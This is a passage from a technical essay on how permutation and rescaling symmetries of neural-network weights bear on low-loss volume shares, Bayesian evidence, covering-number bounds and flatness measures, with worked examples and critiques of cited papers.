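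To count each orbit once, Shen keeps only the weight vectors whose biases are in descending order. Every weight vector has a reordering of this kind, and it has only one unless two biases are equal, which happens with probability zero if the biases are random. (If all biases start at zero, we can sort by each unit's first incoming weight instead.)

Write $\Theta$ for the whole weight space, $\Theta_0$ for the sorted region, $\mathcal L$ for the low-loss set and $\mu$ for either volume or initialisation probability. The $n!$ reorderings of $\Theta_0$ fill $\Theta$, overlap only at ties, and all have the same measure. The low-loss set contains every reordering of each of its points, so each piece of $\Theta$ holds an identical part of it. Therefore

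$$\mu(\Theta)=n!\,\mu(\Theta_0),\qquad \mu(\mathcal L)=n!\,\mu(\mathcal L\cap\Theta_0)$$

and dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{\mu(\mathcal L)}{\mu(\Theta)}=\frac{\mu(\mathcal L\cap\Theta_0)}{\mu(\Theta_0)}.$$

With several hidden layers, the factor is the product $n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_L!$, which is about $1.3\times10^{13}$ for two layers of ten units. It still cancels out of the share.

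The derivation uses only the fact that the low-loss set contains all reorderings of its points. This is also true of the high-loss set and of the set of networks that misclassify a particular image. Dividing out permutations therefore doesn't change the size of the low-loss set relative to the high-loss set.

We can reach the same result without choosing representatives. Let $q$ be the map that sends each weight vector to its orbit. The push-forward measure $\nu$ of a set of orbits $A$ is

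$$\nu(A)=\mu\big(q^{-1}(A)\big),$$

the total measure of all the weight vectors in those orbits. The weight vectors in low-loss orbits are exactly the low-loss weight vectors, so $\nu(q(\mathcal L))=\mu(\mathcal L)$.

We can sample from this measure by drawing a random network and sorting its units. The probability density in the sorted region is $n!$ times the original density, because sorting sends $n!$ different weight vectors to each point.

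Of the two versions of the argument, only the one using $\Theta_0$ assumes that the initialisation treats all units alike. If an unusual initialisation gave the first unit larger weights than the others, reordering would no longer preserve probability, and the share inside $\Theta_0$ could differ from the share in the whole space. The push-forward share would still equal the share in the whole space.

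### An example in the unit square

Suppose a network has two units, each described by one number between 0 and 1. Its weight space is a square, and swapping the units reflects the square across its diagonal. Suppose also that the low-loss set consists of two discs of radius 0.05, one centered at $(0.2,0.8)$ and the other at its mirror image, $(0.8,0.2)$. Each disc has area $\pi\times0.05^2\approx0.00785$, so together they fill 1.57% of the square.

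Sorting the units so that the larger number comes first leaves the triangle below the diagonal, which has area 0.5. Only the disc around $(0.8,0.2)$ lies inside it. This halves both the low-loss area and the total area, so the low-loss share is $0.00785/0.5$, still 1.57%.

The result is different if we follow a single disc, or if the only solution lies on the diagonal:

| Region | Share of the square | Share after sorting |
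|---|---|---|
| Both discs | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| The disc around $(0.8,0.2)$ alone | 0.785% | 1.57% |
| A disc around $(0.5,0.5)$, as the only solution | 0.785% | 0.785% |

The single disc's share doubles because the disc doesn't contain the mirror images of its points. Before sorting, it contains only half of the networks that behave this way. The disc around $(0.5,0.5)$ is its own mirror image, so sorting halves both the disc and the square, and the disc's share stays the same.

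Including the second copy can also multiply the share by less than 2 when the two units are close but not identical. For example, a disc around $(0.52,0.48)$ overlaps its mirror image around $(0.48,0.52)$. Together they fill about 1.32% of the square, so the second copy multiplies the share by about 1.7.

### From one trained network to all its copies

An estimate of the region around one trained network, such as Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M, covers only one of the network's reordered copies. To get the combined share of all the copies, we multiply the estimate by the number of distinct copies, or add the logarithm of that number if the estimate is a logarithm. This assumes that the regions around the copies don't overlap.

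If all $n$ units are different, there are $n!$ copies. If some units are identical, exchanging them changes nothing, and the number of copies falls to

$$\frac{n!}{k_1!\,k_2!\cdots}$$

where $k_1,k_2,\dots$ are the sizes of the groups of identical units. Four different units give 24 copies, while four units of which two are identical give 12. If all four are identical, there is only one copy.

Shen uses the same count to derive a lower bound on the probability that training succeeds. If an algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a solution when it starts close enough, then by symmetry it also converges to each reordered copy from the corresponding neighbourhood. If these neighbourhoods are disjoint, the probability that a random starting point lies in one of them is the probability for a single neighbourhood times the number of distinct copies. Shen makes them disjoint by limiting their radius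 to half the smallest difference between any two non-identical units in a layer. There are more distinct copies when units differ, but two nearly identical units force the neighbourhoods to be small. The result is only a lower bound because training can also succeed from starting points outside the neighbourhoods.

Solutions with coinciding units have fewer copies, which halves their share in the square. But in real networks, functions that need fewer units do not necessarily have smaller shares. Outgoing weight can shift continuously between duplicate units without changing the function, which can enlarge the region around each copy. The square leaves out this effect because its units have no separate outgoing weights.

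Shen also concludes that permutation symmetry makes optimisation easier, since it makes success $n_1!\cdots n_L!$ times more likely. That factor compares all the copies of a solution with one copy, rather than a network that has the symmetry with one that lacks it. Bad weight vectors have just as many copies as good ones, so the number of copies doesn't make training more likely to end at a good one.

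The same paper also gives the volume of the sorted region, which is $(2B)^S/(n_1!\cdots n_L!)$ for a network with $S$ parameters. This volume goes to zero as the width of any one layer goes to infinity with the other widths fixed. Shen suggests that this may explain why wider networks tend to be easier to train.

The limit is correct, but it has little to do with networks of realistic size. In a network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and one output, each additional unit brings $d+2$ parameters, so going from $n$ to $n+1$ units multiplies the volume of the sorted region by

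$$\frac{(2B)^{d+2}}{n+1}.$$

Shen assumes that $B$ is at least 1. With $B=1$ and ten inputs, the volume grows until the layer has about 4,096 units. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a standard handwritten-digit image, it grows until the layer has about $4\times10^{236}$ units. If two adjacent hidden layers widen together, the number of weights between them grows with the square of the width, and the volume goes to infinity instead of zero. Even when the sorted region shrinks, restricting the search to it removes the same fraction of the low-loss set as of the whole space, so a random point in the region is no more likely to have low loss.

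### Minimal search sets

Researchers were already interested in restricting the search this way around 1990. According to Zhao and colleagues, Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990) constructed a cone in weight space that contains a permuted copy of every weight vector. Because a cone contains all positive multiples of each of its points, it takes up the same fraction of every ball centred on the origin. We can use that fraction to measure how much of weight space the cone fills, even though its volume is infinite.

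Chen and Hecht-Nielsen (1991), in *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces*, studied tanh networks, which have sign-flip symmetries as well as permutation symmetries. They showed that a cone forms a minimal sufficient search set for learning. The cone is sufficient because it contains an equivalent of every weight vector, and minimal because no two of its points are related by symmetry, except on its boundary. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, derived simple equations for wedge-shaped and cone-shaped sets of this kind, which occupy "only a minute fraction" of the volume of weight space.

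One way to build such a set for a single hidden layer is to require

$$b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots\ge b_n\ge0.$$

Given any tanh network, we can flip the signs of each unit with a negative bias and then sort the units. This always produces a network in the set, and generically only one.

Any minimal set fills exactly $1/(2^n\,n!)$ of the space, because its images under the $2^n\,n!$ combinations of sign flips and permutations cover the space, overlap only at their boundaries, and all have the same size. With permutations alone, the fraction is $1/n!$.

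The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives a much larger fraction for Hecht-Nielsen's cone, $1/h$ of the parameter space for a network with $h$ hidden units and permutation symmetry. It mentions the existence of a minimal search set separately. A region of that size can be sufficient, but for more than two units it cannot be minimal. For example, the region where the first unit has the largest bias fills $1/h$ of the space and contains a copy of every network, but the other $h-1$ units can appear in any order, so it contains $(h-1)!$ copies of each. Sorting those units by bias as well removes the extra copies and reduces the fraction to $1/h!$. The two fractions are equal for two units. For ten units they are one in ten and one in 3,628,800, and also removing the sign flips reduces the second to about one in 3.7 billion.

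Chen and colleagues show that large numbers of copies of an optimal weight vector lie on the same sphere, because permutations and sign flips leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Chen and Hecht-Nielsen also show that the average distance between copies on a finite sphere goes to zero as the number of weights grows. This presumably refers to neighbouring copies, since flipping the signs of all the hidden units moves a weight vector almost to the opposite side of the sphere.

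In *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on training feedforward networks, Reed and Marks (1999) observe that confining the search to one cone greatly shrinks the search space but still leaves a huge one. They suggest that the restriction might help non-local methods such as genetic algorithms, and cite a test with simulated annealing, a randomised search that sometimes accepts worse solutions. In that test, on the two-input XOR problem, staying within one cone cut the search time by about half.

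Dividing out permutations would not speed up purely random search, because each draw succeeds with a probability equal to the low-loss set's share of the volume, which does not change. In the square, hitting a disc takes about 64 draws on average, whether we draw from the whole square or from the triangle. A method such as annealing moves from point to point, so its search time also depends on the route it takes.

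For gradient descent, Reed and Marks see no good reason to impose the restriction, since all the cones are identical and a hard boundary could create additional poor local minima. They add that gradient descent naturally stays in the cone where it starts. This is true in the square if the steps are small enough. A continuous downhill path can't cross the diagonal, because the two units are identical there and receive equal gradients. But in a real network, crossing from one sorted region to another only requires two biases to become equal. The units can still have different weights and receive different gradients, so one bias can overtake the other and training can pass into another region.

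*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of research notes, reports that Chen and colleagues use the immense number of copies to help explain why networks trained from different starting points behave nearly the same. The copies do show how training runs can end far apart in weight space and still agree. But functions that fit the data badly have copies too, so the copies don't explain why the runs find the same function, or equally good ones.

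### Comparing widths with Bayesian evidence

The number of copies makes a practical difference when we compare networks of different widths. In the Bayesian approach that David MacKay and Christopher Bishop helped to develop for neural networks in the 1990s, the evidence for an architecture is the probability of the training data $\mathcal D$, averaged over a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ on the weights:

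$$p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$ were 1 on the low-loss set and 0 everywhere else, the integral would be the share of prior probability in the low-loss set.

The integral is usually too hard to compute exactly. The Laplace approximation finds one peak $\theta^*$ of the integrand and replaces the integrand near it with a Gaussian of the same height and curvature, which gives

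$$E_{\text{one}}=p(\mathcal D\mid\theta^*)\,p(\theta^*)\,\frac{(2\pi)^{S/2}}{\sqrt{\det A}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of parameters, and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log\big[p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]$ at the peak. The formula covers only one copy of the peak, like the single disc in the square.

If the prior treats all hidden units alike and is unaffected by sign flips, a layer of $M$ different tanh units has $M!\,2^M$ peaks with the same height and shape. Adding up their contributions gives

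$$p(\mathcal D)\approx M!\,2^M\,E_{\text{one}}.$$

The factor cancels when we compare two priors or two solutions at the same width, but not when the widths differ. Going from $M$ to $M+1$ units multiplies it by $2(M+1)$, which is 22 from ten units to eleven. Going from ten units to twenty multiplies it by about $7\times10^{14}$, or adds 34 to its natural logarithm. Leaving it out would understate the evidence for the wider network relative to the narrower one by that amount.

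Sorting the units and fixing their signs would give the same answer. Only one peak would remain, but the prior would be confined to a region $M!\,2^M$ times smaller, so its density at the peak would rise by that factor. It would be a mistake to keep only one peak but still use the prior density for the whole space.

The correction also assumes that the peaks are well separated. If the network has redundant units, equivalent weight vectors form continuous sets, and a sum of separate Gaussians no longer describes the integrand. Even when the peaks are separate, the factor covers only the symmetric copies of one solution. Other solutions that fit the data also contribute to the evidence, so the approximation has to include them separately.

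### Covering numbers

The covering number counts functions up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't depend on how many weight settings produce each function. But upper bounds on it often come from counting points in weight space, and these bounds improve when we leave out duplicate settings.

Shen uses this to tighten the bound for networks with one output. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units, $d$ inputs, $S=(d+2)n+1$ parameters between $-B$ and $B$, and input vectors of length at most $R$, the result is

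$$\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{1}{n!}\left(\frac{16B^2(R+1)\sqrt d\,n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{S}.$$

The proof covers only the sorted region $\Theta_0$, rather than all of $\Theta$, with a fine grid and uses the fact that small changes to the weights cause small changes to the function. For a deep network, the denominator is the product of the factorials of all the layer widths. The paper considers only permutations, not sign flips or rescalings.

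One step of the proof needs a small repair. It relies on a lemma that limits the number of balls needed to cover a region by a multiple of the region's volume. This can't hold for every region, since a single point has zero volume and still needs one ball. For sorted biases, however, we can count the grid points directly. If we round every bias to one of $m$ values, the biases stay in order, and the number of possible lists is

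$$\binom{m+n-1}{n}\le\frac{(m+n)^n}{n!}.$$

The proof uses a finer grid for wider layers, and the constants in the bound are loose enough to cover the difference between $m$ and $m+n$ unless $\varepsilon$ is very large. The bound for one hidden layer therefore still holds at any tolerance of practical interest.

The factorial looks impressive by itself. Shen notes that for 128 units it is about $10^{215}$, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the known universe. To see how much it improves the bound, we have to take logarithms:

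$$\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le S\log\left(\frac{16B^2(R+1)\sqrt d\,n}{\varepsilon}\right)-\log n!$$

Suppose the network has 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, with $B=R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The network then has 100,609 parameters, and the bound without the factorial is about $10^{609{,}642}$. Dividing by $128!$ lowers the bound to about $10^{609{,}426}$, which reduces its logarithm by 0.035%.

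The relative saving is small because $\log n!$ is less than $n\log n$, while the parameter term contains more than $(d+2)n$ logarithms, each at least as large as $\log n$ for any reasonable tolerance. Dividing by the factorial therefore removes less than $1/(d+2)$ of the parameter term. The relative saving is largest when each unit has few weights. With a single input and the other settings unchanged, it is about 12%.

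The saving also has little effect on guarantees about new data. In the results Shen cites, the error from using a finite training set depends on $\log\mathcal N(1/N)/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For the network with 784 inputs and $N=60{,}000$, the bound on this ratio is about 38, and the factorial lowers it by 0.008. Shen acknowledges that all such bounds grow with the number of parameters and can become vacuous for very overparameterised networks.

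The paper doesn't derive a lower bound, so it doesn't show how close the estimate is to the true covering number. The factorial also doesn't change the exponent $S$, so the relative saving shrinks as the tolerance decreases. The later bound by Deng and colleagues also lowers the exponent, which requires dividing out rescalings as well as permutations.

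## Dividing out rescalings: infinite volume, flatness and the choice of representative

Permutations were easy to divide out because each network has finitely many reordered copies and reordering preserves volume. Neither is true of rescaling, whose orbits are continuous and unbounded. Moving along an orbit stretches some directions of weight space and shrinks others.

### How rescaling changes volume

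Suppose a unit has $p$ incoming parameters (its weights and bias) and $q$ outgoing weights. Rescaling by $\alpha$ multiplies $p$ coordinates by $\alpha$ and divides $q$ coordinates by $\alpha$, so the volume of any region changes by the factor

$$\alpha^{p}\cdot\alpha^{-q}=\alpha^{p-q}.$$

Unit A in the network $\theta$ has two incoming parameters and one outgoing weight, so doubling the incoming parameters and halving the outgoing weight doubles the volume of a small region around $\theta$. For a unit with 784 inputs, a bias and 10 outgoing weights, multiplying the incoming parameters by $\alpha$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $\alpha$ multiplies volume by $\alpha^{775}$, which is about $2\times10^{233}$ when $\alpha=2$.

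Rescaling preserves volume only when $p=q$. Otherwise the copies of a low-loss region have different volumes, and the cancellation that kept the share fixed under permutations no longer works. Even when $p=q$, there are infinitely many copies, so we can't divide by their number. Keeping one representative per orbit doesn't help either, because the representatives form a lower-dimensional set, which has zero volume.

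### A unit with two weights

The smallest example is a single unit without a bias, $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, trained on one example with input 1 and desired output 1. The output is $uv$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. If we accept an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ well below 1, the solutions are the points with $u>0$ and $|uv-1|\le\varepsilon$, which form a narrow band around the hyperbola $v=1/u$. Rescaling moves a point $(u,v)$ along its hyperbola to $(\alpha u,v/\alpha)$, and it preserves area because $p=q=1$.

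At a given $u$, the band has height $2\varepsilon/u$. In the box $|u|,|v|\le B$, the hyperbola runs from $u=1/B$ to $u=B$, so the area of the band is about

$$\int_{1/B}^{B}\frac{2\varepsilon}{u}\,du=4\varepsilon\ln B.$$

This grows without limit as the box expands. The area of the box is $4B^2$, which grows much faster, so the share of the box that the solutions fill tends to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$:

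| $B$ | Area of the solutions | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.023% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.00046% |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.0000069% |

The same set is infinite by volume and negligible by share, and both results come from the far ends of the hyperbola, where one weight is huge and the other tiny. Random initialisation almost never produces such weights. If $u$ and $v$ are independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, with density $\varphi$, the probability of a solution is about

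$$\int_0^\infty \varphi(u)\,\varphi(1/u)\,\frac{2\varepsilon}{u}\,du=\frac{K_0(1)}{\pi}\,\varepsilon\approx0.134\,\varepsilon,$$

where $K_0$ is a Bessel function. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is about one draw in 750. The integral is finite because the Gaussian density falls so quickly along the hyperbola: at $(10,0.1)$ it is about $2\times10^{21}$ times lower than at $(1,1)$, although both points compute the same function.

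### The quotient has no built-in length

For positive $u$, the product $z=uv$ determines the function, and each orbit has a different value of $z$. The quotient is therefore a line, and the solutions become the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Saying that this interval has length $2\varepsilon$ assumes that $z$ is the right coordinate for measuring length.

Suppose we choose representatives and measure how much of weight space they cover. The rule $u=1$ gives the points $(1,v)$ with $v$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which form a segment of length $2\varepsilon$. The rule $u=v$ gives the points $(\sqrt z,\sqrt z)$, which form a diagonal segment of length about $1.41\varepsilon$.

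The rules disagree about which functions occupy more space, so they differ by more than a harmless constant factor. If the desired output is 100 instead of 1, with the same tolerance, the rule $u=1$ still gives $2\varepsilon$. The rule $u=v$ gives $0.141\varepsilon$, a tenth of its earlier value, because $\sqrt z$ changes more slowly when $z$ is large. A contrived rule such as $v=1/u^2$ reverses the order, giving about $4.5\varepsilon$ for the target 1 and $400\varepsilon$ for the target 100.

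For permutations, we can define the distance between two orbits as the shortest distance between any member of one and any member of the other. This works because reordering preserves distances. The same definition fails for rescalings, because it can put different orbits at distance zero. For example, the points $(u,1/u)$ and $(u,100/u)$ lie on the hyperbolas $uv=1$ and $uv=100$ and are $99/u$ apart, which we can make as small as we like by increasing $u$.

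Another idea is to cancel the infinite part of the area. In the coordinates $z$ and $u$, the area element is

$$du\,dv=dz\,\frac{du}{u}.$$

The integral over $u$ is infinite but the same for every orbit, so we can drop it and keep $dz$, which again gives $2\varepsilon$. This works only because $p=q$. If the unit also has a bias, then $p=2$ and $q=1$, and the answer depends on whether we track the scale by the length of the incoming weights or by the size of the outgoing weight. If we track the incoming length, the remaining density doesn't depend on $s$, the product of the incoming length and the outgoing weight. If we track the outgoing weight, the density is proportional to $|s|$, so units with $s=100$ get 100 times the density of units with $s=1$.

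The push-forward measure avoids the choice of representative, but it requires a starting measure on weight space. If that measure is ordinary area, every interval of $z$ has infinite size. If the weights are standard Gaussian, the probability is $0.134\varepsilon$ for the target 1 and about $1.5\times10^{-45}\varepsilon$ for the target 100. If the Gaussian weights have standard deviation 10, these probabilities become $0.0150\varepsilon$ and $0.00134\varepsilon$, so the target 1 is only about 11 times as probable as the target 100.

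Once a measure is given, dividing out rescalings can be useful in practice. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) does this for PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a network's error on new data in terms of the KL divergence between a distribution over trained weights and a prior chosen in advance. Dividing out rescalings from both distributions never increases this divergence. The reduced divergence is hard to compute exactly, so the paper looks for the rescaling of the trained distribution that minimizes its divergence from the prior. The result lies between the exact reduced value and the original divergence.

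For the scalar unit, rescaling the weights can greatly reduce the divergence from the prior. Let the prior be the standard Gaussian, and let the trained weights be Gaussian around $(10,0.1)$ with standard deviations 1 and 0.01. The divergence is 54.1 nats. Dividing $u$ by 10 and multiplying $v$ by 10 gives a distribution around $(1,1)$ with both standard deviations equal to 0.1. This distribution produces the same random functions, but its divergence from the prior is only 4.6 nats. In the paper's experiments, optimising over rescalings often made uninformative guarantees informative.

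This doesn't contradict the rule that the push-forward leaves shares unchanged. The rule applies to sets made of whole orbits, while a distribution over trained weights usually concentrates on a small part of each orbit.

### Flatness as a local measure of size

Researchers often describe the size of a solution by how flat the loss is around it. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region and sharp if it rises quickly. According to an influential hypothesis, flat minima generalise better, meaning they give smaller errors on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling undermines this hypothesis under several common definitions of flatness.

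One definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within a tolerance. In the scalar unit, that volume is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove the same for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither weight matrix is zero. They start with a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays within the tolerance. Multiplying the first layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the second layer's by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume of the box by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, rescaling can give the box any positive volume.

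If they are equal, the box keeps its volume but moves. Take the square around $(1,1)$ in which both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Rescaling by 2.5 puts $u$ between 2.25 and 2.75, and rescaling again puts it between about 5.6 and 6.9. Repeating this gives infinitely many regions that don't overlap, each with area 0.04, so their total area is infinite. All minima are therefore infinitely flat by this definition, so it can't be used to compare them.

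Other definitions use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the scalar unit with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the Hessian at a minimum is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&uv\\uv&u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0$ and $u^2+v^2$. The zero belongs to the direction along the hyperbola. Across it, the curvature is 2 at $(1,1)$, about 100 at $(10,0.1)$ and about 10,000 at $(100,0.01)$. The same function can be as sharp as we like. Dinh and colleagues prove this for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian.

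Rescaling can enlarge many Hessian eigenvalues at once. If the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest weight matrix has $n_{\min}$ entries, some rescaling pushes at least $r-n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any chosen value. For example, a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs has 1,280 weights in its smaller matrix. If its Hessian has rank 10,000, rescaling can make at least 8,720 eigenvalues arbitrarily large together.

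A related measure is the highest loss within a small ball around the minimum. We can make it misleading by shrinking the first layer until its norm equals the radius of the ball. The ball then contains a network whose first layer is zero, so its output doesn't depend on its input. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem when the measure is restricted to a random subspace.

These results show that sharp copies exist, but not that training finds them. Rescaling also cannot reduce the curvature of the scalar unit below 2. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that each connected valley of global minima in a network of scalar weights has exactly one flattest point. For our unit it is $(1,1)$. For a chain of $m$ weights whose product must be 1, it is the point where every weight has size 1. The curvature there is $m$, so gradient descent needs smaller steps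 for deeper chains. Gradient descent with small steps nearly conserves $u^2-v^2$, so a run that starts with $u$ and $v$ of similar size will usually end near the flattest copy.

I therefore read the theorems as an objection to explaining good generalisation by flatness in raw weight space alone. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima standard algorithms find tend to be flatter when they generalise well, but they object that every solution that generalises well has a sharp copy that generalises equally well.

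### Measures that rescaling leaves unchanged

Dinh and colleagues raised a second objection, which is easy to confuse with the first. We can describe the same network in different coordinates, rather than moving to another copy of it. If we write $s=u/10$ and use $(s,v)$ in place of $(u,v)$, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at the network $(u,v)=(1,1)$ rises from 2 to 101, although only the units have changed.

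Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, answer this objection. Measuring curvature requires a Riemannian metric, a rule that assigns a length to every small step and may vary from point to point. In ordinary coordinates the metric is usually the identity matrix, so people leave it out and then forget to transform it. If $G$ is the metric, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ at a minimum are the same in all coordinates. In the example, the change from $u$ to $s$ turns the identity into $G=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, and

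$$G^{-1}H=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}100&10\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

again has eigenvalues 0 and 2.

This doesn't remove the effect of rescaling, because $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are two different points in the same coordinates. With the ordinary metric, their curvatures are still 2 and about 100, however carefully we transform $G$. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave symmetry to future work. They also allow any positive-definite matrix as the metric, so their result keeps the chosen metric consistent but doesn't determine which one to choose.

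For curvature to agree across rescaled copies, the metric must be unchanged by rescaling. For nonzero weights, one such metric measures relative changes, with squared length $du^2/u^2+dv^2/v^2$. A 1% change in $u$ then has the same length whether $u$ is 1 or 10, and the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

Researchers proposed other invariant measures soon after the 2017 paper. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) defines flatness through the products of weights along paths from input to output, which rescaling doesn't change, and presents this as a direct answer to Dinh and colleagues. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a measure for each unit that is invariant under rescaling of its weights, then takes the sum or maximum over units.

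So invariant measures exist, but there are many of them, and they rank functions differently. In the scalar unit we can compare three, for the targets $c=1$ and $c=100$ with loss $\tfrac12(uv-c)^2$:

| How we measure steps | What this assumes | Length of the solution interval, $c=1$ and $c=100$ | Curvature, $c=1$ and $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the change in the output | Only behaviour on the training data matters | $2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ | 1 and 1 |
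| By ordinary distance at the copy with $u=v$ | Equal absolute changes count equally, and the flattest copy stands for the rest | $1.41\varepsilon$ and $0.141\varepsilon$ | 2 and 200 |
| By relative changes in the weights | Equal percentage changes count equally | $1.41\varepsilon$ and $0.0141\varepsilon$ | 2 and 20,000 |

The measure in each row gives the same values for every rescaled copy, but the function with output 100 is as sharp as the other in the first row, 100 times sharper in the second and 10,000 times sharper in the third. Requiring invariance therefore rules out bad measures but isn't enough to identify a good one. Unsurprisingly, *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025), which analyses how flat minima relate to symmetries and conservation laws, still finds no commonly accepted definition of flatness.

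### Quotient flatness and the path of training

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness directly on the quotient. The theory covers the regular part of weight space, where the quotient is smooth, and equips that quotient with a fixed Riemannian metric. Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian of the loss in this metric. (Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper solution.) For a network that fits all $n$ training examples exactly under squared loss, it takes a simple form:

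$$\mathrm{Flat}^Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert a_i\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the gradient, on the quotient, of the network's output for example $i$.

The main result connects this quantity to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. Let $B$ now be the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the steps. Near an exact solution, one step multiplies a small displacement by $I-\eta A$, where $A$ is the average of the matrices $a_ia_i^{\mathsf T}$ over the batch. Miyagawa calls the solution stable if this doesn't increase the squared displacement on average, whatever its direction. Adding up the condition over all directions gives

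$$2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)\ge\eta\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2).$$

The expected trace of $A$ is $\mathrm{Flat}^Q$, and the expected trace of $A^2$ is at least $(\mathrm{Flat}^Q)^2/B$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Flat}^Q\le\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

With a batch of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a stable solution has quotient flatness of at most 100.

The proof is short and correct, but it assumes that SGD itself runs on the quotient, with gradients taken in the quotient's metric. Actual SGD changes the weights. For the scalar unit with target 1, one ordinary gradient step changes the product $z=uv$ by approximately

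$$-\eta\,(u^2+v^2)(z-1).$$

The factor $u^2+v^2$ can differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. At $(1,1)$ with $\eta=0.1$, each step removes about 20% of a small error. At $(10,0.1)$ with the same $\eta$, each step reverses the error's sign and makes it about nine times larger, so training moves away from the solution. Each metric in the table gives this function a curvature of 1 or 2, well below the limit $2/\eta=20$, so by any of these metrics both settings should be stable.

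*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) states the missing condition explicitly. To describe SGD on a quotient, it assumes that the average step and the random variation around it are "projectable", meaning that their effect on the quotient depends only on the orbit and not on the representative. The paper's theorem for transformers requires the same condition, and the paper recommends checking the condition before using the reduced description. Ordinary gradient descent on the scalar unit does not satisfy it.

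The dependence on the representative can be useful. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) separates a vector of path products, which rescaling leaves unchanged, from a "path kernel", which rescaling changes. For the scalar unit, the path product is $uv$, and the kernel corresponds to the factor $u^2+v^2$. The method chooses a rescaling that makes training in the weights behave more like gradient descent on the path products. This choice affects training because SGD does not run on the quotient.

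The units of the metric matter too. Multiplying all lengths on the quotient by 10 reduces quotient flatness by a factor of 100, and a learning rate of 0.1 in the new metric produces the same steps as 0.001 in the old one. The bound holds in both metrics, but its $\eta$ is the practitioner's learning rate only if the metric matches how training moves the network.

Miyagawa tested the bound on a ReLU network with 10 hidden units and 4 inputs, trained on 25 samples generated by a smaller network. Once the loss was below $10^{-7}$, Miyagawa evaluated stability and quotient flatness for 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Eleven combinations were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound. The test used the same definition of stability as the theorem, so this had to happen if the proof and the code were correct. The result is therefore little evidence about whether ordinary SGD prefers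 solutions with low quotient flatness.

The paper then uses quotient flatness to limit how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, and from this bounds the error on new data. The bound assumes that most new inputs lie close to training inputs and that the network is linear around each training input. In a second experiment, with widths from 6 to 40, 28 of 32 networks fitted the data, and all 28 had errors below the bound. The test inputs were chosen within a distance of 0.15 of the training inputs, so the closeness condition held by design. In the one run whose history the paper shows, quotient flatness rose as the loss fell, so training moved towards a sharper solution in the chosen metric. Miyagawa lists the small scale of the experiments and the dependence of the exact formula on squared loss as limitations.

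### Hessian spectra across rescaled copies

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) derives the metric from the network's outputs instead of leaving the choice of metric open. The squared length of a small change in the weights is the average squared change it causes in the outputs on the training examples. A small change along an orbit therefore has length zero, and a change in any other direction must have positive length for the metric to work on the quotient. Because lengths are defined on the quotient, they don't depend on which representatives we choose, so we can scale each unit's incoming weights to length 1 or use any other rule.

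This metric exists only when there are enough training examples. A network with $m$ units and $d$ inputs, without biases, has $m(d+1)$ weights, of which $m$ only set scales. The remaining $md$ directions must all affect the training outputs, which requires at least $md$ examples. The network in Miyagawa's first test has $md=40$ and only 25 examples, so the metric doesn't exist for it. The Fisher metric, a standard metric built from a model's output probabilities, has the same difficulty. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it becomes singular when a network has too many parameters.

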